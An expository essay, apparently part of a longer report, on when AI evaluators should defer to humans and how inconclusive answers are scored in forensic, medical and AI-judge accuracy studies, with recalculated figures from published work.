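Whether an evaluator should defer depends on the human's error rate and cost as well as its own confidence. If it is only 60 per cent sure, it should still keep an item that the human would get wrong 45 per cent of the time. Even if it is 90 per cent sure, it should defer when the human is almost never wrong on such items and costs almost nothing.

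Madras and colleagues tested the idea by predicting which criminal defendants would reoffend, using their records. They lacked data on real officials' decisions, so they trained a second model with extra information to simulate the human, then reversed about 30 per cent of its predictions for defendants of below-average age. This simulated human was less accurate overall than the first model. A system that learned where the human was reliable still beat both, and deferred more often on older defendants. A system that considered only its own uncertainty gained much less from the same simulated human. The truth labels came from the dataset's record of reoffending, which neither the first model nor the simulated human influenced.

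*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) trains the classifier and the deferral rule as a single network. If there are ten possible labels, the network has eleven outputs, and the eleventh means "defer". Each training example needs the right label and the human's own answer. Training always rewards a high score for the right label, and also for "defer" when the human was right. In the ideal case, each label's score becomes proportional to the chance that the label is right, and the "defer" score to the chance that the human is right. If the best label has a 70 per cent chance and the human an 80 per cent chance, the scores are 0.39 and 0.44, so the network defers. Picking the highest score therefore applies the rule above with t = 0.

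Joint training helps most when the classifier cannot do well on every case. Mozannar and Sontag simulated two groups of cases, one of which the human judged well. A simple classifier trained on all the cases had to compromise between the groups, while a jointly trained one could leave the first group to the human and fit the second. Joint training raised the accuracy of the whole system by 6.4 percentage points on average. Researchers have since extended the method to several experts. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) points out that minimising many of the training losses may not produce a perfect division of labour, even when the models could achieve one.

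### Human error on contested items

All of these methods require knowing how often the human is wrong on the deferred items, which is hard to find out when the items are contested. The person who receives such an item often has the same training as the panel and sees the same material. If five mathematicians have split 2, 2 and 1 over a solution, deferring to another mathematician adds a sixth opinion.

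Suppose an evaluator defers 30 per cent of its items, all of them contested, and errs on 8 per cent of the rest. Leave aside the cost of time. If testers assume that people err on contested items as often as they do on agreed ones, say 10 per cent of the time, the system's error rate is

0.7 × 8% + 0.3 × 10% = 8.6%

If people in fact err on 35 per cent of contested items, it is

0.7 × 8% + 0.3 × 35% = 16.1%

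A filtered gold set can supply only the first figure, because it has no answer keys for contested items. Even the 10 per cent requires people from outside the panel, because under a unanimity rule the panel's own labels would put human error at zero and the system's at 5.6 per cent.

The wrong figure can make deferral look worthwhile when it is harmful. If the evaluator would get 30 per cent of the contested items wrong, its overall error rate without deferral is 14.6 per cent. Deferral would lower that rate by 6 percentage points according to the first calculation, but raise it by 1.5 points according to the second, and the user would still have to pay the reviewers.

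How much worse people do on contested items depends on why the panel split. If verdicts are yes-or-no and every reader has a 90 per cent chance of being right on every item, two readers will split on 18 per cent of items through random slips, and a third reader will still be right on 90 per cent of those. If readers are instead right 95 per cent of the time on four fifths of the items and 60 per cent of the time on the rest, two readers will split on about 17 per cent of items. A third reader will be wrong on about a quarter of those, compared with 9 per cent of the items on which the first two agreed.

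Mozannar and Sontag's test with real human labels shows a mild version of this effect. They simulated a typical worker by drawing from the labels that fifty online workers had given each CIFAR-10 picture, and treated the dataset's own label as correct. The simulated worker was wrong on 4.8 per cent of pictures overall, but on 9.0 per cent of cats and only 2.2 per cent of horses. The last column below, calculated from the published averages, gives the approximate human error rate on the pictures each system deferred.

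| Method | Share kept | Classifier error on kept pictures | System error | Human error on deferred pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training, with human errors predicted for unlabelled pictures | 51.7% | 0.8% | 3.7% | 6.8% |
| Joint training in two steps | 60.8% | 1.9% | 4.0% | 7.2% |
| Separate confidence estimates for classifier and human | 79.5% | 3.9% | 4.9% | 8.8% |

All three systems deferred pictures that were also harder than average for people. The system that deferred the fewest pictures deferred the hardest ones, and people made errors on these almost twice as often as they did overall.

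In the ChatArena check by Jung and colleagues, people agreed less on the pairs that the system declined, which suggests the same for AI judges. If one person had judged each declined pair, and the majority label counted as correct, h would have been at least about 0.185, the share of labels on those pairs that went against the majority. It would probably have been higher, because each label helped form the majority it was compared with. One version of the system matched plain GPT-4 at a d of about 0.31, which would leave at most about 0.12 for the person's time.

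### CoDoC and later medical results

In medicine, a later test can often show whether the human was right. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*, used such tests to develop CoDoC, a deferral system for diagnostic AI models that users cannot retrain. CoDoC uses past cases with a known AI score, clinical verdict and diagnosis to estimate the range of scores in which doctors are more accurate than the AI. It smooths these estimates because positive cases are scarce. It then defers new images with scores in that range to doctors and accepts the AI's verdict on the others.

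The main test used mammograms from 25,856 women in England, where two readers interpret each mammogram and a third opinion may settle the result. The truth label came from biopsies and 39 months of follow-up, whether or not the readers had agreed, and 414 women were found to have cancer. Screening there is every three years, so the follow-up was long enough to include the next round and reveal cancers the readers had missed.

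Ordinary double reading detected 67.6 per cent of the cancers and cleared 96.1 per cent of the women without cancer. When CoDoC deferred to double reading, it detected 68.3 per cent and cleared 96.9 per cent. The number of human readings fell from 2.1 to 0.7 per case, and the number of women recalled for further tests fell from 48 to 41 per 1,000. The abstract reports 25 per cent fewer false positives, but the clearance rates imply a fall of about a fifth.

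Double reading therefore missed about a third of the cancers, although some may not have been visible at the time. A shorter follow-up can hide such errors. In one of the American test sets, cancer meant a positive biopsy within 120 days, and the readers detected 96.7 per cent of about 30 cancers. Doctors often order a biopsy because a reader is suspicious, so a cancer the reader missed could count as a healthy case. The patients and screening practices also differed, so the follow-up may explain only part of the gap in detection rates. *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, which tests a similar referral rule, restricts its analysis to cancers detected at screening and normal results confirmed by follow-up, so its human error rate excludes cancers that the whole screening process missed.

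Dvijotham and colleagues also tested CoDoC on chest X-rays from 23,954 people in Dhaka, half of them reserved for testing, using a laboratory test for tuberculosis as the ground truth. For three of five commercial AI systems, CoDoC cleared 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points more of the people without the disease while detecting about as many cases. It did not improve results for the two strongest systems, which were much better than the radiologists. The researchers checked whether any rule based on those two systems' scores could help, and found almost no gain even when they allowed up to ten separate deferral ranges and trained the rule on the test cases themselves.

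The division of labour can be clearer in other tasks. In *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist*, radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis and the model was better at early liver fibrosis. Combining the two reduced the need for a radiologist's assessment by 74 to 92 per cent.

The CoDoC results come from simulations that reused past verdicts, and Google DeepMind (2023) described the setting as hypothetical. The English readers reached those verdicts while reading a full screening caseload. A reader given only the deferred cases, roughly a third of the total, would see a different mix and might make more or fewer errors on the same images.

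### Escalation in content moderation

For most of the work that AI judges do, no test can settle the right answer as a biopsy can. *LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) studies language models that decide whether posts and videos break a platform's rules. A second, simpler model predicts whether each verdict is right, using the first model's output probabilities, its stated confidence and whether it answered "inconclusive". If the predicted chance is too low, the case goes to a human reviewer. The researchers estimate that a review costs about 0.64 times as much as an undetected error, based on reviewers' pay and the business that errors would lose.

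For GPT-4o mini on a set of English texts, reported costs fell from 127 dollars when the system trusted every verdict to 38 dollars when it escalated 148 cases (16 per cent). The best simple confidence rule escalated 331 cases and cost 132 dollars.

The total cost must be more than 38 dollars, because the 148 reviews alone cost about 80 dollars, at about 0.54 dollars each. The published formula subtracts the cost of an error each time the system escalates one, although it never charged for that error. The formula implies that the system escalated about 100 of the 150 errors in the test set. The other 50 cost about 0.85 dollars each, or about 42 dollars, which brings the total to about 122 dollars. That is about 4 per cent less than the cost of trusting every verdict, whereas the published figures imply a saving of 70 per cent. The second model still costs much less than the simple confidence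 rule, which costs about 219 dollars on the same basis.

Even the smaller saving depends on reviewers always reproducing the datasets' existing labels, which the experiment treated as the truth. No human reviewed the escalated cases. If reviewers got 4 per cent of them wrong, the saving would disappear. At the 35 per cent error rate in the example above, the total cost would be about 166 dollars, well above the cost of never deferring. Bachar and colleagues acknowledge that real costs vary with the severity of the error and the reviewer's expertise.

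### When reviewers run out of time

If an evaluator judges 10,000 items a week and defers 3,000 of them, at ten minutes each, people must spend 500 hours a week on review, which takes 12 to 13 full-time reviewers. If the reviewers can take only 1,000 items, the evaluator has to judge the other 2,000 or leave them waiting. Suppose the evaluator errs on 8 per cent of uncontested items and 45 per cent of contested ones, while people err on 35 per cent of contested items. The system's error rate is 16.1 per cent if people review all 3,000 contested items, 18.1 per cent if they review 1,000 and the evaluator judges the rest, and 19.1 per cent if they review none.

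When human capacity is limited, the system should defer the items on which a human is expected to reduce the loss most. *Possible strategies for use of artificial intelligence in screen-reading of mammograms* shows how quickly the benefit can fall off. It applied an AI system to 122,969 past examinations in Norway and simulated several ways of dividing the work. Double reading had found cancer in 0.61 per cent of all examinations. That figure would have been 0.60 per cent if radiologists had read only the half with the higher AI scores, and 0.53 per cent if they had read only those with the top score, about a tenth of the total. Reading the examinations between the top tenth and the halfway point would have found one more cancer for roughly every 570 examinations. Reading the lower half would have found one more for about every 5,000, though rounding makes that figure very uncertain.

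A better deferral rule can also reduce the number of cases humans must review. *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis* (Liu, Gallego and Barbieri, 2022) added an estimate of diagnostic uncertainty to a learned deferral rule. For fluid around the lungs, the system deferred 36 per cent of patients with the estimate and 69 per cent without it, at the same F1 score of 0.96.

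An AI judge's uncertainty is a poor guide to where human time will help if it mixes real disagreement among people with the judge's ignorance of what people think. Another label can reduce the ignorance but not the disagreement. *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, 2026) separates the two. Lail, who works for Composo AI, asked a judge to predict how 100 annotators had divided over each of 3,113 ChaosNLI items. Lail set aside half of each item's labels as the truth and started the system with between zero and ten of the rest.

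Lail then compared rules for choosing which tenth of the items to send for more labels. Choosing the items with the highest total uncertainty reduced prediction error by 8.2 units, while choosing those on which the judge was most ignorant reduced it by 15.0. But choosing the items with the fewest labels reduced it by 14.3, so the experiment does not show that the more complex method is needed. The judge's stated confidence was no help, averaging above 90 out of 100 even though its predictions were often far off. The test also counts a correctly predicted even split as a success, but a reviewer would still have to decide whether to pass or fail the item.

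### More reviewers, more time or better evidence

Defenders of deferral can reply that several reviewers could vote on a contested case, or one could take longer than the panel did. If each reviewer independently has a 65 per cent chance of being right on every contested item, a majority of three is wrong 28 per cent of the time, and a majority of nine 17 per cent. In the example with 30 per cent deferred, using three reviewers instead of one reduces the system's error from 16.1 to 14.1 per cent, and using nine reduces it to 10.8 per cent. If the loss also includes reviewers' time, going from one reviewer to three reduces it only if each review counts as less than about 0.034 of an error.

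The gain from more votes also depends on reviewers making separate mistakes, because a majority vote can't correct a mistake that most of them share. Suppose reviewers are right 90 per cent of the time on half of the contested items and 40 per cent of the time on the other half. A single reviewer is still wrong on 35 per cent of all the items, but three reviewers are wrong on 34 per cent and five on 35 per cent. With a very large number of reviewers, the error rate approaches 50 per cent because the majority is almost always wrong on the second half.

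*Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening* tests replacing one of two human readers of retinal photographs with an AI system, followed by arbitration. This substantially reduced the human workload and, in some settings, performed comparably to two human readers. The labels treated as truth came from adjudication, so the result shows how well this procedure matched a more thorough one and would not reveal mistakes in the adjudicated labels.

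New evidence can settle a case that more opinions cannot. The doctor in the melanoma example can order further tests, and the laboratory test in Dhaka could settle cases that the X-rays left open. Bachar and colleagues propose sending uncertain cases to senior reviewers when evidence is missing or ambiguous, and changing the platform's rules when they do not cover a case. A rule change can settle many later cases.

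What reviewers are shown also affects their judgment. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) studied people who checked facts in AI outputs. Combining human and AI ratings according to the AI's confidence worked better than relying on either alone. An AI assistant made the people more accurate, but they relied on it too much when it showed its own verdict, explanation and confidence. Showing only search results and evidence led to more appropriate trust. A reviewer who sees the evaluator's verdict first may therefore repeat its error, in which case the review takes time without adding an independent judgment.

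If a slower but more reliable procedure exists, testers can use it to measure h instead of taking a figure from the agreed items. They would apply the procedure to a random sample of contested items and have ordinary reviewers judge the same items under normal working conditions. With about 90 items, an error rate near 35 per cent would have a margin of about 10 points either way. If 30 per cent of items are deferred, that becomes a margin of about 3 points in the system's error rate.

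## Inconclusive results in forensic and medical testing

A reviewer who receives a contested case may also be unable to decide it. This happens so often in forensic and medical work that both professions have a standard answer for it, such as "inconclusive" or "non-diagnostic", and both have argued for years about how to score that answer. Their studies are a useful comparison because the researchers usually know the truth about each item, from how they made it or from a later test, so they can work out what the score would have been under a different rule.

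### Four ways to count an inconclusive answer

Firearms examiners compare the marks that guns leave on bullets and cartridge cases to judge whether two specimens came from the same gun. They may answer "identification" (same gun), "elimination" (different guns) or "inconclusive". Monson, Smith and Peters (2022), in *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners*, tested 173 American examiners on 8,640 comparisons, half of bullets and half of cartridge cases. Researchers call this a black-box study because it scores the examiners' answers, not how they reached them.

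A false positive here is an identification of specimens from different guns, and a false negative is an elimination of specimens from the same gun. For bullets, Monson and colleagues estimate a false-positive rate of 0.656 per cent and a false-negative rate of 2.87 per cent, using a model in which each examiner has their own error rate. The raw counts give nearly the same figures (0.70 and 2.92 per cent):

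| Bullets | Identification | Inconclusive | Elimination | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same gun | 1,076 | 288 | 41 | 1,405 |
| Different guns | 20 | 1,861 | 961 | 2,842 |

When the bullets came from different guns, examiners answered "inconclusive" almost two thirds of the time. The next table shows how the results change when those answers are treated differently.

| How inconclusive answers count | Same gun: wrong | Same gun: right | Different guns: wrong | Different guns: right |
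|---|---|---|---|---|
| As correct | 2.9% | 97.1% | 0.7% | 99.3% |
| As wrong | 23.4% | 76.6% | 66.2% | 33.8% |
| Left out altogether | 3.7% | 96.3% | 2.0% | 98.0% |
| In the denominator only | 2.9% | 76.6% | 0.7% | 33.8% |

The first and last rows have the same error rates, so a reader cannot tell from an error rate alone which rule the researchers used. Someone who hears that examiners wrongly match 0.7 per cent of bullets from different guns may assume that they correctly eliminate the other 99.3 per cent, when they eliminate only a third. In *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons*, Guyll, Madon and colleagues (2023) describe an earlier study with a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. That rate implies a true-negative rate of 99 per cent if inconclusive answers are left out, but examiners had eliminated only 65 per cent of the specimens from different guns.

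Monson and colleagues deliberately made the task hard by choosing guns that mark poorly, many of them made one after another on the same equipment, and steel ammunition, which takes marks less readily than brass. About 7 per cent of the examiners worked under laboratory policies that let them withhold an elimination based on fine marks alone. Some of the 1,861 inconclusive answers may therefore reflect these policies rather than the examiners' doubt.

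All of these rates exclude another 73 bullet comparisons. Examiners called 58 of them unsuitable for comparison, and the other 15 had missing or unclear answers. They hardly matter because they make up only 1.7 per cent of the bullet comparisons, but leaving them out is a small hidden abstention in a study that reports its inconclusive answers openly.

### The handwriting dispute

The choice between these rules caused a public argument in 2022. In *Accuracy and reliability of forensic handwriting comparisons*, Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues (2022) reported on 3,713 decisions that 86 professional document examiners made about samples by different writers. The examiners definitely attributed the samples to one person in 114 cases, which the study reported as a false-positive rate of 3.1 per cent.

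In *On the (mis)calculation of forensic science error rates* (2022), Kukucka objected that this calculation effectively counts inconclusive decisions as correct. Excluding them gives 114 errors in 3,166 decisions, or 3.6 per cent. In *Reply to Kukucka* (2022), Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues answered that they do not count inconclusive decisions as errors in the false-positive rate or as correct in the true-negative rate, and that they had already published several figures, including the one Kukucka wanted.

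Hicklin and colleagues used the last rule in the table above, but Kukucka thought they had used the first. The reply is right about the full set of published rates. But Kukucka's worry is reasonable for anyone who sees only the 3.1 per cent, because an error rate alone doesn't show which of the two rules was used.

Counting only definite answers had about ten times as much effect on the error rate. Examiners could also say that one person had "probably" written both samples, but the 3.1 per cent covers only definite statements. Kukucka calculated that counting the wrong "probably" answers as errors too would raise the rate to 8.2 per cent, which Hicklin and colleagues corrected to 9.3. They argue that merging the two levels blurs a distinction that examiners make deliberately in casework. The error rate of an AI judge that gives graded verdicts likewise depends on how confident a verdict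 must be before testers count it.

### Whether an inconclusive answer can be a mistake

Monson and colleagues argue that an inconclusive answer cannot be an error, because it makes no claim about which gun fired the bullet. Bullets can be damaged or poorly marked, and an examiner who has too little evidence to decide should say so. Allowing inconclusive answers also protects suspects from guesses. In their view, adding these answers to false positives would combine a measure of harm with a measure of how often the evidence is insufficient.

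Itiel Dror and Nicholas Scurich took the opposite position in 2020. They accept that some evidence is too poor to decide, but hold that "inconclusive" is wrong when the evidence is good enough for a verdict. They proposed identifying such cases by asking a panel of independent experts or by using the pattern of answers in the study itself. In an earlier paper with Glenn Langenburg, Dror warned that the inconclusive option can become an "easy way out".

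Under a proposal to make "inconclusive" the right answer to some items, an examiner who correctly identified the gun on such an item would be marked wrong. Guyll and colleagues report that critics consider this illogical. Panels are also unreliable judges of what the evidence can support. Monson and colleagues cite a study in which thirteen firearms examiners compared the same twenty sets of specimens and agreed unanimously only on the seven that matched. A unanimity filter would have removed all the non-matching specimens from the gold set, so nobody could have made a false positive on it.

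They also cite a large palm-print study in which examiners made 45 identifications that contradicted a consensus for exclusion. The consensus was wrong in 36 of these cases. The figure does not measure how often consensus fails in general, because it covers only cases in which an examiner had seen a match. But these cases show that dissenting examiners can be right far more often than the majority in a particular kind of dispute.

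Swofford, Lund and seven colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tried to resolve the argument in *Inconclusive decisions and error rates in forensic science* (2024) by distinguishing method conformance from method performance. Conformance is whether the examiner followed the procedure. If the procedure requires a certain quality of marks for a verdict and the bullet lacks them, "inconclusive" is appropriate and an identification is inappropriate, even if it is true. Performance is how well the method's answers separate specimens with the same source from specimens with different sources. For performance, an inconclusive answer is neither right nor wrong.

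Error rates alone can't describe performance. Swofford and colleagues give the example of two methods, one that always answers "inconclusive" and one that is always right, which both have an error rate of zero. They therefore want researchers to publish the full table of results, with two rows for the truth and three columns for the possible answers, as in the bullet counts above. Readers can then apply whatever penalty for abstention they choose.

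The full table also shows how strongly an inconclusive answer supports either conclusion. Suppose one method gives that answer for 10 per cent of same-source pairs and 40 per cent of different-source pairs, and a second method does the reverse. Both could make errors on 1 per cent of each kind of pair, but an inconclusive answer would be evidence of different sources if it came from the first method and of a common source if it came from the second, by a factor of four in each case.

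Real examiners resemble the first method. In the bullet data, an inconclusive answer was about 3.2 times as likely for different guns as for the same gun. Guyll and colleagues tested 228 examiners on cartridge cases from two models of pistol. In their counts, the ratio was 3.2 for one model and about 49 for the other, although the second ratio is based on only three inconclusive answers for same-gun pairs. They recommend that prosecutors disclose inconclusive results to the defence, since they tend to favour the suspect.

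Swofford and colleagues' distinction settles how to count inconclusive results, but conformance is hard to check. Checking it requires a written standard for when the evidence is sufficient, and firearms examiners use a standard of "sufficient agreement" that leaves much to individual judgment. Until laboratories write more precise rules, someone who thinks a colleague reported an inconclusive result too readily can cite little except other examiners' opinions.

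### Comparisons that nobody scored

An examiner may also leave an item unanswered. Kukucka suspected that this had happened in the handwriting study, but Hicklin and colleagues replied that participants could not choose their comparisons. The researchers had also ordered the comparisons so that even a half-finished set would be representative.

Other studies have much larger gaps. Khan and Carriquiry (2023), in *Hierarchical Bayesian non-response models for error rates in forensic black-box studies*, reanalysed the palm-print study mentioned above. Of 328 examiners who enrolled, 226 returned at least one answer. Each of the 226 received 22 comparisons of prints from different sources, which makes 4,972 in all:

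| Outcome | Comparisons |
|---|---|
| Correct exclusion | 1,773 |
| False identification | 12 |
| Inconclusive | 775 |
| No answer, or print judged to be of no value | 2,412 |

The original researchers reported a false-positive rate of 0.7 per cent excluding inconclusive answers and 0.4 per cent including them. By these counts, the second figure should be 0.5 per cent. Both rates leave out the last row, which holds nearly half of the comparisons.

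Khan and Carriquiry model the missing answers by giving each examiner a probability of making an error and a probability of answering. The model is hierarchical, meaning that these probabilities come from a distribution shared by all examiners, so data from the group help estimate them for an examiner who answered few items. In one version, examiners are equally likely to answer whether or not they would be wrong. The other version allows these likelihoods to differ, and if examiners tend to skip items they would get wrong, it adds those unobserved errors to its estimate.

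Khan and Carriquiry conclude that the true error rate could be at least 8.4 per cent if inconclusive answers count as correct, and over 28 per cent if they count as missing. The second figure would require examiners to be wrong on about 43 per cent of the comparisons they did not decide, which is close to guessing, compared with 0.7 per cent of those they did. The data give little direct support for that figure but do not rule it out, since the worst-case bounds run from 0.2 to 64 per cent. Khan and Carriquiry say that their models do not solve the problem. The original study released nothing about the items that examiners skipped, and the second version of the model was difficult to fit.

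Their best evidence that examiners avoid items they would get wrong is that all twelve false identifications came from examiners who answered most of their comparisons. But those examiners also had more chances to make an error. Examiners who answered half or fewer gave at most about a quarter of the answers, so it could be partly luck that none of the twelve errors came from them.

In the same data, inconclusive answers were a poor guide to which items produced false identifications. At least one examiner answered "inconclusive" on 117 of the 126 different-source items, but a majority did so on fewer than 30 per cent of those 117. Removing the items that a majority found inconclusive would have eliminated only three of the twelve false identifications. The error rate per verdict may still have been higher on those items, because fewer examiners gave a verdict on them.

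### A proficiency test with a consensus key

Forensic laboratories regularly buy tests to check their staff. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* (Scurich and Albright, 2026) examines a firearms test that the company Collaborative Testing Services ran in 2023. Error rates on the company's firearms tests are usually 1 per cent or less. Lawyers cite these rates in court, although the company says they are not industry error rates.

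In the 2023 test, about 280 examiners compared four bullets with samples from a known gun. None of the four came from that gun. One came from an obviously different type of weapon, and 98 per cent of examiners eliminated it. For the other three, which were much harder, examiners identified the bullets with the known gun in 19.2 per cent of answers, eliminated them in 32.4 per cent and answered "inconclusive" in 48.5 per cent.

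The company accepted "elimination" because it was true and "inconclusive" because it was the most common answer. About 81 per cent of answers on the three hard bullets were therefore marked correct, although only 32 per cent were eliminations. Leaving out the inconclusive answers gives a false-positive rate of 37 per cent (161 of 433), while Scurich and Albright put it at up to 35 per cent. Counting inconclusive answers as wrong gives an error rate of 68 per cent across all answers.

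One reason to accept both answers is that the examiners did not all receive the same evidence. A gun can mark bullets differently from shot to shot. When a committee of the examiners' professional association investigated the results, a committee member bought two copies of the test. The bullets in one copy were marked well enough for a verdict, but those in the other were not. So "inconclusive" was probably the best available answer for some examiners, though the pooled figures can't show how many.

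The committee also found that some false identifications came from examiners who were reluctant to abstain. One examiner believed that the laboratory no longer allowed inconclusive results and reported the verdict that seemed nearest. Others assumed that at least one bullet had to match. Marking every inconclusive answer as wrong would give examiners another reason to guess, and in casework a wrong guess can help convict an innocent person.

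An examiner who may answer "inconclusive" in effect sets two thresholds, one for identification and one for elimination, and declines to judge everything in between. Testers then learn nothing about performance on those comparisons, which are the hardest, and the average for the rest looks better. Albright (2022), in *How to make better forensic decisions*, suggests a way around this problem. Scurich and Albright recommend that examiners instead give a confidence rating with every judgement, which testers could use to see how accuracy changes with confidence, as they would with a risk–coverage curve. But a test without an inconclusive option no longer measures what examiners do at work, where many of them feel strongly that they must be free to decline.

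### The three-by-two table and intention to diagnose

Medical researchers usually begin with a two-by-two table of positive and negative test results for patients with and without a disease. An unclear result fits in neither row. A three-by-two table gives it a row of its own, as in this example from El Chamieh, Vielh and Chevret (2022), in *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure*. The test draws cells from a breast tumour with a thin needle, and a specialist examines them for cancer. The table covers the tumours whose true status the hospital established later:

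| Needle test | Cancer | No cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 815 | 1 |
| Suspect | 120 | 32 |
| Negative | 25 | 586 |

The conventional count excludes the middle row, which gives a sensitivity of 815 out of 840, or 97.0 per cent, and a specificity of 99.8 per cent. In the worst case, where every suspect result is counted as wrong, sensitivity falls to 84.8 per cent and specificity to 94.6 per cent.

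Diagnostic researchers call the worst-case rule "intention to diagnose". It counts an unclear result as a false negative if the patient has the disease and as a false positive if the patient does not (Pavlou, Kurtz and Song, 2021, *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*). The rule multiplies sensitivity by the share of diseased patients who get a clear result, which El Chamieh and colleagues call the positive test yield. The test gave a clear result for 87.5 per cent of the cancers, and 0.875 × 97.0 per cent equals the worst-case figure apart from rounding.

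The rule is harsh for this test because it counts 120 women with suspect results as missed cancers, as if they had been given the all-clear. "Suspect" means that the specialist strongly suspects cancer but can't confirm it, and 120 of the 152 suspect tumours in the table were malignant. Pathologists went on to examine tissue from nearly all of them. If a suspect result instead counts as positive for women with cancer and negative for the rest, sensitivity is 97.4 per cent.

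The worst case also leaves out 53 samples with too few cells to examine. El Chamieh and colleagues excluded them on the assumption that they were missing completely at random. That assumption looks doubtful, because 18 of the 50 whose true status is known were cancers (36 per cent), compared with 61 per cent of the tumours in the table. Counting these samples as wrong too would lower sensitivity to about 83 per cent and specificity to about 90 per cent.

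### Coronary CT scans

The best-known comparison of these rules concerns CT scans of the arteries that supply the heart. Calcium deposits can make parts of an artery unreadable, so unclear results are common and may be related to disease. Schuetz and colleagues pooled 26 studies and calculated the area under the curve in several ways. This area is the probability that the test ranks a randomly chosen patient with the disease above a randomly chosen patient without it. According to Pavlou and colleagues, it was 0.93 under intention to diagnose and 0.96 to 0.99 under the other approaches, which included excluding the unreadable segments and excluding the patients who had them.

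*The Diagnostic Performance of Coronary Artery Angiography with 64-MSCT and Post 64-MSCT*, another meta-analysis, found a similar pattern. Of the study-quality features it examined, only the handling of uninterpretable results explained differences between published results. In studies that did not report including such results, a positive scan was about 11 times as likely in a patient with the disease as in one without it, compared with about 7 times in studies that included them. Those studies may have differed in other ways.

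Statisticians disagree about whether intention to diagnose gives the better answer. *A trivariate meta-analysis of diagnostic studies accounting for prevalence and non-evaluable subjects* reanalysed the same 26 studies with a model that treats patients with unreadable scans as missing data. The model's estimates were close to those from leaving these patients out. Stahlmann and colleagues also cite work that found intention to diagnose can substantially bias estimates of accuracy.

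Much of this disagreement comes from asking different questions. A manufacturer may want to know how well doctors can detect disease on a readable scan, which counting unreadable scans as errors would understate. A patient deciding whether to have the scan needs to know how likely it is to give a clear answer, and leaving out unreadable scans overstates that likelihood. Estimates of it can also go out of date. *The effectiveness of coronary computed tomography angiography and functional testing* notes that older scanners produced most of the non-diagnostic results in its pooled data, and that counting these conservatively lowered both sensitivity and specificity.

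A third rule classifies an inconclusive result by what doctors would do next. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Coronary CT Angiography*, a study of candidates for heart-valve replacement, 78 of 285 vessels were unreadable. Overall accuracy was 87 per cent without them and 66 per cent with them. Including them also lowered the share of positive results that were correct from 56 to 27 per cent, but the share of negative results that were correct stayed at 95 per cent. This suggests that the researchers counted unreadable vessels as positive, which makes sense if every such patient would go on to an invasive examination. Few of the 78 vessels seem to have been diseased, so most of those examinations would have found nothing.

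Many studies still exclude inconclusive results, the rule that makes a test look most accurate. Stahlmann and colleagues cite reviews which found that 40 per cent of coronary CT studies excluded missing or inconclusive results, and that only about a third of diagnostic studies adequately reported how often inconclusive results occurred and how they handled them. They also separate two kinds of inconclusive result that may need different treatment. One is an uninterpretable result, such as a blurred image, after which a doctor can often repeat the scan. The other is an intermediate result, between clearly positive and clearly negative, which is a valid measurement that a repeat test may reproduce.

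### ChatGPT and ovarian masses

AI evaluators now face the same rule. Soccio, Di Napoli and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Meet Gynecologic Ultrasound*, gave ChatGPT (GPT-5) written descriptions of 300 masses in or near the ovary and asked whether each was benign or malignant. They compared it with an expert and two established aids, a checklist called the Simple Rules and a risk model called ADNEX. Laboratory examination after surgery supplied the truth. The main analysis counted every missing verdict as a misclassification, and a second one left those cases out:

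| Method | Masses without a verdict | Accuracy, missing verdicts counted as wrong | Accuracy on verdicts given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0 | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| ADNEX | 0 | 74.7% | 74.7% |
| ChatGPT, with a blood test result | 13 | 74.7% | 78.0% |
| ChatGPT, without it | 27 | 73.3% | 80.6% |
| Simple Rules | 74 | 66.7% | 88.5% |

Which of the two ChatGPT versions ranks higher depends on how inconclusive answers are scored. The version without the blood test made ten fewer wrong classifications but left fourteen more masses undecided, so it ranks higher if an inconclusive answer counts as less than about 0.7 of an error. In their main analysis, Soccio and colleagues count it as one full error.

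The Simple Rules move from last place to first, slightly above the expert. But the expert classified all 300 masses, including the 74 that the rules could not classify and that may have been harder. A fairer test would score the expert on the same 226 masses. Clinicians could also use the rules first and refer the other 74 masses to the expert. This combination would be as accurate as the expert working alone if the expert classified 62 of those 74 correctly (84 per cent). The rules would still have classified three quarters of the masses, a share that neither of their accuracy figures shows.

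### When the reference has no answer

In these forensic and medical examples, the truth is known but the test or examiner gives no verdict. A contested item has no answer key even if the evaluator answers it, so the intention-to-diagnose approach does not apply. The evaluator discussed earlier is right on 56 of 70 retained items. Counting the 30 contested items as errors would give it a score of 56 per cent, however well it judged them, and would penalise it for the panel's failure to agree.

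The closest medical equivalent is a reference test that is itself indeterminate. For this situation Pavlou and colleagues recommend extending the table to three by three, so that unclear results on either side remain visible. The following invented example shows such a table for an AI judge that marks 100 solutions as sound or flawed:

| Judge's answer | Panel: sound | Panel split | Panel: flawed |
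|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 36 | 18 | 4 |
| No verdict | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Flawed | 3 | 7 | 24 |

Leaving out inconclusive answers removes the middle row, and consensus filtering removes the middle column. A tester who does both would report that the judge was right on 60 of 67 items, or 90 per cent, and the score would exclude a third of the collection.

The middle column shows that the judge gave a verdict on 25 of the 30 contested items and abstained on 5, or 17 per cent, while it abstained on only 4 per cent of the agreed ones. The judge can tell to some extent which items are contested, but it usually rules on them anyway. The column can't show how often the judge was right.

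Medical studies offer little guidance on how to interpret a large share of indeterminate reference results. In the coronary CT studies, only 0.1 per cent of reference results were indeterminate, whereas several AI benchmarks discard 15 to 30 per cent of items. Recruitment can also exclude cases before they receive a reference result. Soccio and colleagues included only women whom doctors had selected for surgery, so their table omits masses that doctors preferred to leave in place.

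Swofford and colleagues also use a three-by-three table, but to compare one examiner's answers with another's. They warn that such a table measures reproducibility (how consistently people apply a method), not how well the method finds the truth. The warning also applies to the corner cells of the table above if the key is only the panel's opinion.

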